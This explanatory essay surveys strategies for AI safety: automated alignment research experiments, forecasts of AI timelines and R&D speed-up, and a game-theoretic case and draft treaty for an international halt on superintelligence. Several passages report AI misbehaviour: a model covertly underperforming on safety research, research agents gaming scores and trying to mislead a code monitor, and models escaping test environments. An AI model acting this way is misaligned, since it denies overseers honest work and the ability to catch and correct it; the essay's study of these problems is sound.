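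Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's Marcus Williams, who has no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. Williams suggests that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. That would also explain why an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. If Williams is right, the model isn't scheming, but the safety research is still worse. Carlsmith treats sandbagging mainly as a problem with schemers, but developers now seem likely to face a version of it in models that have no plan.

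### Too little time

Carlsmith admits he has no clever answer to a shortage of time. AI could start to improve itself so quickly that even a good alignment MVP wouldn't finish its work in time. A company might also give it too little computing power or too few staff. Alignment is a young field, with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on. He replies that companies must put in the effort and slow capabilities progress long enough for that effort to be useful. Automation would shorten the necessary slowdown, but he doesn't claim it would remove the need for one.

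He also considers alternatives, including a long global pause and a fast move to brain emulations, and thinks it unwise to count on any of them. So he wants people to try extremely hard to automate alignment research, although he thinks this could plausibly fail in several ways.

### An experiment on faults that tests can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried the easiest part of this plan. They chose ten faults that have good tests, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). They looked for ways to train each fault out of a small open model.

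Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, picked a training method and wrote it up before seeing how well the method worked. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities failed.

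On each benchmark, or standard test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, so an agent couldn't succeed by mastering one benchmark and ignoring the others. With two benchmarks, for instance, scores of 80% and 20% would give 40%, and zero on either would give zero.

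The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their best method also outperformed the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

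In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. This is close to what the incremental plan requires. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The correction used only about 2,400 training examples.

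The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. However, these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might have been harder to catch.

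Nobody yet knows whether the improvements would persist after heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. Chen and colleagues also warn that some faults may show up only after an AI agent has worked for days. Each attempt to fix such a fault would then take far longer than half an hour, and alignment could fall behind capabilities even with automated researchers.

### A test of research judgement

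An alignment researcher also has to decide which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI can do this by asking models to choose the better of two safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, drawn from a set of 50. For each pair, one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident in both scores.

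The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Other researchers, who had not joined the discussion behind each choice, agreed an estimated 77% of the time. All the other models scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best on general tests of AI agents.

With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. Part of the weakness may be easy to correct. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to.

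The human judgments used as the standard are not very reliable either. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the humans had discussed their choices while the models had not, and one of the paper's authors conceded that it might be fairer to compare the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter estimated that the humans had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with the experts could sometimes have been right.

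Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers that the same research communities later published. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the papers on presentation and furthest behind on chance of success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which makes it less likely that the models had found opportunities people had missed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found in biology trials that Claude Mythos 5.2 tended to overestimate how new small variations on existing work were.

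### Why each camp can claim the results

The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues didn't need good judgement, because a bad idea soon got a low score and they tried another. Humans had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them, and Chen and colleagues expect humans to keep making those decisions. A model tested on *TASTE*, however, has to choose before there are any results. AI systems doing research in 2026 are therefore good at improving a score but much less reliable at deciding what is worth scoring.

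People who want to stop AI can point out that they worry most about faults that appear only in stronger systems, and that agents have no score to improve without a benchmark for those faults. Nate Soares read the GPT-6 Astra findings as a sign that developers have no idea what is going on inside their models and should back off from letting AI improve itself. The *TASTE* results also cast some doubt on Carlsmith's assumption that any AI able to escape human control could also do top-level alignment research. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are very capable agents, yet they did about as well as guessing when choosing between safety proposals, so dangerous abilities might arrive well before good research judgement.

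Supporters of human enhancement can argue that the field lacks judgement and that smarter people would have more of it. Carlsmith adds that enhanced humans might have human-like values by default, whereas developers have to instil them in an AI. But *TASTE* gives the argument about judgement only modest support. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the researchers' disagreements to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise. More intelligence might help there, but some of those questions probably need experiments.

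For people who want to align AI, progress has been cheap and has come in the order Carlsmith recommends, with experimental work first. Fable 5's judgement may improve as well, since its score on *TASTE* rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, but no other model tested gained consistently from the extra time. How much judgement matters depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is a steam engine problem, AI systems could fix most of the important faults without much judgement of their own.

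## How much time is left, and how much does each strategy need?

AI systems that can do alignment research will help only if they have time to finish it. The choice of strategy therefore depends on when people expect AI to match the best humans at AI research, and on how fast they expect it to improve after that. These are separate beliefs, but people often discuss timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated capability, as if only one date mattered.

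The arrival date matters most for anything that takes a long time to prepare, such as a treaty, human enhancement or Kosoy's mathematical theory. The speed of progress afterwards matters most to people who plan to align AI with AI's help, because the AIs most useful for that research would appear just as progress began to accelerate. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that the fast case would mean something like ten years of progress in six months. At that pace, 20 times the normal one, more than three years of ordinary progress would happen during a two-month safety test, and the model would be obsolete before the results came in.

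The chance of stopping advanced AI also depends on how fast it progresses. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would make the danger visible. If progress were sudden, they might see the danger too late to negotiate.

Any of these plans also has to work before the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point may come before the catastrophe itself. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes it from the date when AI visibly takes over.

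### What the forecasts are about

Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He explains why he changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates in the same week, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues describe in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The table compares their forecasts with those of Erdil and Ord.

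| Forecaster | What is forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would rather keep them than the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
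| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ord, July 2026 | AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that at least doubles the pace of science | Median 2038 |

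A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival. Ord's median still allows for a much earlier date, and he told Wiblin that he could not rule out arrival in nine months.

Erdil's main disagreement is with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%. They differ over whether AI systems with a fixed stock of chips could keep making themselves better at AI research, each improvement leading to the next, for long enough to transform their abilities. Erdil doesn't think the evidence supports much confidence that they could. Kokotajlo expects today's weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research. So although they give different dates, much of their dispute is about how fast AI would improve once it can do the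 research itself. They agree that even Erdil's probability is high enough that a serious plan is needed.

Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 the best models could hardly solve problems from a high school competition, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI is much better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new theories. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want training methods that work and don't need to know why they work.

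Ord is less sure that this kind of ability is enough. Current models may be able to drive AI progress if it mostly comes from trying small changes and keeping the ones that help, but there is little evidence that they can supply rare new ideas if it needs those too. The alignment experiments showed a similar gap between improving a score and choosing what to score. Patel seems right that this gap hinders capability research less than alignment research, which is bad for alignment because capabilities could accelerate first.

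### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic influenced the AI Futures Project more than any other evidence. METR based it on 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, on these figures AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

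Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but has little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR considered most useful out of the public report, so outsiders have to rely more on METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

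In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR treats this as very weak evidence, and individuals could speed up a lot while the company speeds up only modestly, since researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) instead used the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times what it had been in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

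Patel points to how heavily the companies now use AI in their research. Anthropic reported that by August Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. But these figures measure use rather than progress, which could stay steady even as AI does a growing share of the work if each advance also becomes harder to find.

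Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks give a misleading picture of real work. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show that real work is much messier than the benchmarks suggest, and that AI can complete only much shorter stretches of it. Naam uses OpenAI's data to track how long a person would take to do the tasks that its AI completes with 80% reliability. Between June and October, that time grew much more slowly than popular forecasts implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail, so his findings and METR's could both be accurate for the companies they describe.

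Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that raises a more general doubt. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that new ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. If the difficulty rises faster than AI's ability to deal with it, the feedback loop weakens.

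*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which a team based at Princeton gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them based on poor data, and they left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. However, the experiment covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers.

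AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, at least on work with a clear measure of success. The shortest timelines depend on this effect continuing to grow, which is much less certain. Lifland and colleagues projected the trend in several simple ways and got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports, so their similar results could all be wrong for the same reason.

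### How past forecasts have done

Even well-informed people have recently underestimated how much AI R&D is accelerating. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) that METR's team did not foresee a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's figure because six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

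The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake at first. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI advanced from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. METR then reported that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%.

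The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030 until the METR report, and is now 2027. A strategy that makes sense only for one of those dates could stop making sense within a few months.

### A forecast that left room for slow strategies

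In July 2023, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who favours human enhancement, gave a much longer timeline in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT 2023). He put the chance of AGI arriving within about 10 to 15 years at 3–10%, with a further 40–45% over the following 45 years or so and a median of about 2075. He defined AGI as AI that affects the world the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out. He warned that the numbers were little more than guesses.

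His reason was that AGI probably needed several more big ideas about intelligence. Such ideas often depend on earlier ones, so hiring more researchers would not bring them much sooner. He argued that language models did well on short, easily scored tasks with many examples, and that people were wrong to infer from this that the models understood things as humans do.

AI has since advanced most in mathematics, where proofs can be checked, which fits part of Benson-Tilsen's account. The progress fits less well with his claim that language models would fail to recognise new analogies well within human ability. Ord, for example, describes an AI disproving a famous conjecture by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. Benson-Tilsen gave at most a 10% chance that the AI he was forecasting would arrive in his early window, which ended between 2033 and 2038. Ord's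 timeline is fairly long by the standards of 2026, but he gives an even chance of something similar by 2038.

Benson-Tilsen's 2075 median dates from 2023, and he may well hold a different view now. It still explains why enhancement looked attractive, since a child born in 2030 would be 45 by 2075. His 2025 case for enhancement appeals to the reversal test and doesn't depend on any particular date, although how useful enhancement would be still depends on how much time is left.

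### How long each strategy takes

Only the alignment figures in the next table come from published views, and those views disagree. The other figures are rough estimates that assume no help from superhuman AI. Ord thinks some treaties and institutions may take many years but gives no figure.

| What has to be ready | Time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk; decades if the problem is medium-hard | Sourced: Amodei for the first figure, Häggström for the second |
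| A treaty between the United States and China | 2–5 years | Estimated: the first US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles took two and a half years of talks, from 1969 to 1972 |
| Enhancement of adults | 10–20 years, if it works | Estimated: scientists still need a method with a large effect, followed by years of medical trials |
| Children born with enhancement | 20–30 years | Estimated: even with existing methods, the children need about 20 years to grow up and train |
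| Whole brain emulation | 20–50 years | Estimated: scientists have mapped a fruit fly's brain of about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion |

If Patel or the AI Futures Project is right, no form of enhancement will be ready in time unless something delays AI. By Ord's or Erdil's median date, enhanced adults might barely be ready, but enhanced children would still be at school or not yet born. AI tools could shorten the laboratory work in the last three rows, but not the time children take to grow up. So anyone who favours enhancement has to expect either that AI will arrive late or that a halt will last for decades.

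Unlike the strategies in the other rows, a treaty moves the deadline for all of them, but only if it comes into force before the point of no return, and only for as long as it holds.

### Why a short timeline doesn't settle the matter

Suppose dangerous AI is two years away, a treaty would take four years and alignment would take six. Neither would be ready in time, and people can draw opposite conclusions from this. Someone who thinks diplomacy can't be rushed may put all their effort into alignment, hoping it is easier than it looks. Partial progress on alignment is also useful, whereas an unfinished treaty may restrain nobody. Someone who thinks alignment can't be rushed will want to stop AI, because a halt would give researchers the time they need to solve it.

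Lifland and colleagues take the second view. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They call for an industry-wide pause, ideally followed by an international agreement. A few companies could agree to pause much sooner than governments could negotiate a treaty, and their pause would give governments time to negotiate. But the pause may not last long enough. Carlsmith considers it unwise to count on a long one, so he is more inclined to work on alignment whatever happens.

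People with long timelines also disagree about strategy. Ord's and Erdil's median timelines are only two years apart, yet Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. People with the same timeline disagree partly about which task can be done quickly, and partly about how much risk to accept from an unlikely early arrival of advanced AI.

### Preparing for AI that arrives late

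Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is below 50%, though not far below. He rejects any plan that needs time beyond 2027, and any plan that assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback if it doesn't. A field with many projects can meet both tests, though a single project rarely can.

Benson-Tilsen explained in 2023 why the field may fail to do this even if its forecasts are right. Suppose everyone correctly believes that AI will probably arrive within ten years. Each funder looks at the same list of projects and supports the few at the top, all of which help within ten years. A project that would help only after 30 years gets nothing, even if it would use the money better than another project in a crowded field. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders see no good ones to support.

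Ord recommends a similar spread of work, with different people specialising in early and late arrival. He argues, for example, that starting an international alternative to a national AI programme would be pointless with two years left, but with ten it could be the most important project of all. He accepts that work on early arrival has advantages, since it addresses the period when society is least prepared, and he thinks governments still neglect it. Safety researchers, by contrast, may be giving too little attention to late arrival.

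Slow projects should get a smaller share of effort because AI may kill everyone before they finish, but they should still get some, because many people who could contribute to them have no useful way to help with a fast project. A halt would also delay AI, so people who are trying to bring about a halt have particular reason to want slow projects already under way. Benson-Tilsen calculated that if only enhanced humans can solve alignment, producing them a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. In that case, starting enhancement research a year earlier shortens the halt needed by roughly a year.

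## Could an international halt be agreed and enforced?

A halt gives slow projects more time only if it covers every country that could build dangerous AI. The most important are the United States and China, where most frontier work happens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A lasting halt therefore requires the two rivals to agree and to monitor both each other and everyone else.

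### Would either side have a reason to hold back?

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the comparison is right, the United States and China will race even if both would rather not.

Carlsmith thinks the comparison may make the problem look harder than it is. In his example, one country's leaders believe the chance of human extinction is 50% if they build superintelligence first, 60% if their rival does, and 10% if neither country rushes.

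Carlsmith puts no values on these outcomes, but a few simple ones show what the choice depends on. Let extinction be worth 0 to the leaders, and a surviving world that their own country leads be worth 1. A surviving world that the two countries share is worth m, which is somewhere in between. If the rival holds back, the leaders compare two numbers:

- rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- holding back is worth 0.9 × m

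Leaders have a reason to hold back, even if no treaty forces them to, if they think a shared world is more than about 56% as good as one they dominate (m above about 0.56).

The comparison between the leaders' choices changes if the rival rushes. Suppose m is 0.7, a world led by the rival is worth 0.2, and two countries that both rush are equally likely to finish first. The table shows what each choice is then worth to the leaders.

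| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Rush | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Each country's leaders do best by doing whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. There are two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both rush, because neither country gains by changing course alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, only the outcome where both rush is stable. The two countries would face that situation if m fell to 0.5, because holding back would then be worth 0.45 against a restrained rival, while rushing would still be worth 0.5.

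In a stag hunt, the main obstacle is trust. On the numbers in the table, the leaders should hold back if they think the rival is more than about 62% likely to do the same. Inspections help by raising that estimate. Carlsmith warns that confident predictions of cheating can cause cheating, since a country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush first.

He also points out that holding back could be the best choice even against a rival who rushes, if a second country rushing adds enough risk. That seems unlikely for most governments. In the table, the value of both rushing would have to fall from 0.29 to below 0.08.

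A bigger problem is leaders who don't believe in the risk. If they put the chance of extinction at zero, rushing against a restrained rival is worth 1 to them and holding back is worth only m, so they rush. They may not even want an agreement that they know the rival would keep. If they expect an 80% chance of winning the race, racing is worth 0.84 to them and the shared world only 0.7. The other country's best choice is then to rush too, because its rival certainly will, however much its own leaders fear extinction.

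Partial disbelief has a similar effect. Someone who thinks rushing carries a 10% risk and mutual restraint a 2% risk will hold back only if m is above 0.92. So people who disagree about how hard alignment is will also tend to disagree about whether governments will ever want a halt.

### What governments and voters did in 2026

On 29 September, Donald Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A leader who means this literally puts m close to zero and will rush regardless of what China does.

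Trump said it while presenting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety agreement he signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for all AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and a committee of the board oversees the whole process.

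The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method for testing models. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that some of the companies had already taken or promised some of the same steps.

The White House has since given dates for the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord therefore commits companies to check their own work, but it doesn't commit them to stop training at any level of capability, or commit the government to act if a check fails.

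A bill introduced in September would go much further. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place
- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban, and the "corporate death penalty" for companies
- a US policy of seeking international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere

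Senator Sanders' bill to ban superintelligent AI defines superintelligence loosely. The definition includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best humans, and it may cover systems already in use. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders' office justified the bill partly by citing the summer's escapes from test environments.

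Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence has not become law. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Those odds have changed somewhat. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer judges strong AI legislation much more likely than before, but notes that Trump would still have to sign it (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Congress could override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house, and a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. Casar has made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority, according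 to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

Transformer doubts that AI decided many races in the election outside some local contests and ballot measures. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures, where opponents complained about electricity bills, water and pollution. The election was not a vote on superintelligence, but many of the voters who opposed data centres could still join a coalition for restricting AI. Scher and colleagues expect some people to support a halt for reasons unrelated to misaligned AI.

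In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

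The essay doesn't commit China to anything either. It is slight evidence that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously, which an American president would need to believe before holding back. But a government can express worry without meaning it, and one that planned to rush would also want its rival to think it was worried.

By December, neither government had committed to limiting how capable its AI becomes. Carlsmith calls political will the first and most central bottleneck, but thinks people who dismiss a halt rely too much on the present mood. He thinks governments could become willing to do far more as AI changes more lives and evidence of danger accumulates. The labs and Congress moved quickly in the autumn, which supports him, but this is much better evidence about American politics than about what the two countries could agree.

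### Why chips are the usual point of control

Governments can often see data centres from satellites, though not algorithms. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and need buildings to hold them. Scher and colleagues also point out that few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Two or three companies make most of the specialised memory the chips need.

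The main exception is China's own chip industry, which is still far behind. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but the cause of the gap is national, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) suggests that the industry is still becoming useful. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, said Huawei chips already handle substantial traffic for one of its models. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories, in addition to monitoring TSMC and ASML.

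The gap makes the country in front less willing to agree than its rival, because it gives up more by stopping. If the United States would win a race four times out of five, and the other numbers from the stag hunt stay the same, American leaders would need to be about 72% sure that China was holding back before doing the same, while Chinese leaders would need to be only about 39% sure of the United States. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would make the United States give up its technological lead.

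### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a possible treaty with a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council would run inspections and could adjust the treaty's limits. The main limits are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict what a model can do before training it.

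| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with more than 10^22 operations but within those limits | Only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only with listed techniques |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
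| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own a cluster that large. Such a cluster would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The limits on chips and on training therefore reinforce each other, because a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is too slow to be a practical way to exceed the main training limit.

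Countries would have 120 days to find all their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities, although big data centres could stay where they are and keep their owners. Inspectors would monitor each facility continuously, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and would rerun some declared work to check whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training needs chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections would make large-scale training impractical while still letting a company serve its customers. Reliable monitoring built into the chips might take another two to five years to develop.

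A country that suspected a secret site elsewhere could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision, and inspectors could make up to 20 such visits to each country a year. However, the council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other by satellite and other means. The draft also offers whistleblowers protection and asylum.

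Limits on computing alone would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations. So the agreement would also restrict research into:

- better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI
- training spread across many small or distant clusters
- more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them

Work on specific applications, such as medicine or self-driving cars, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think enforcement is possible partly because the field is small. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

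Each country would set its own penalties for individuals, high enough to deter them. A country that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, the loss of its chips, or sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment. The draft includes force so that no government thinks it could accept the sanctions and carry on.

The November 2025 draft lets people keep running existing models, on the grounds that those models could not do much to advance superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is no longer true. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that once AI can substantially automate its own development, a halt must also control how people use existing models, which requires more invasive measures. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need inspectors to check what models are working on, and nobody yet knows how well they could do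 that.

### Hidden sites, holdouts and withdrawal

Some clusters would still be small enough to hide under the agreement. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 chips are hard to conceal and that intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The table combines these judgements with their figure for the speed of 16 H100s.

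| Hidden H100s | Chance of discovery | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very high | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably high | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Low | 4 months | 32 years |

The last column is a useful guide to what a secret project could achieve. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world when they came out. With 2026 methods, a cluster that spies would probably miss needs years or decades to perform 10^26 operations, though many Claude models needed fewer. Hidden sites would therefore be a tolerable problem if methods did not improve.

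Cheating by a state is more worrying than cheating by a company. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a determined government can enforce a ban at home, but he compares the international problem to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective way to verify compliance. The Soviet Union signed it but ran a huge secret weapons programme across many facilities for years.

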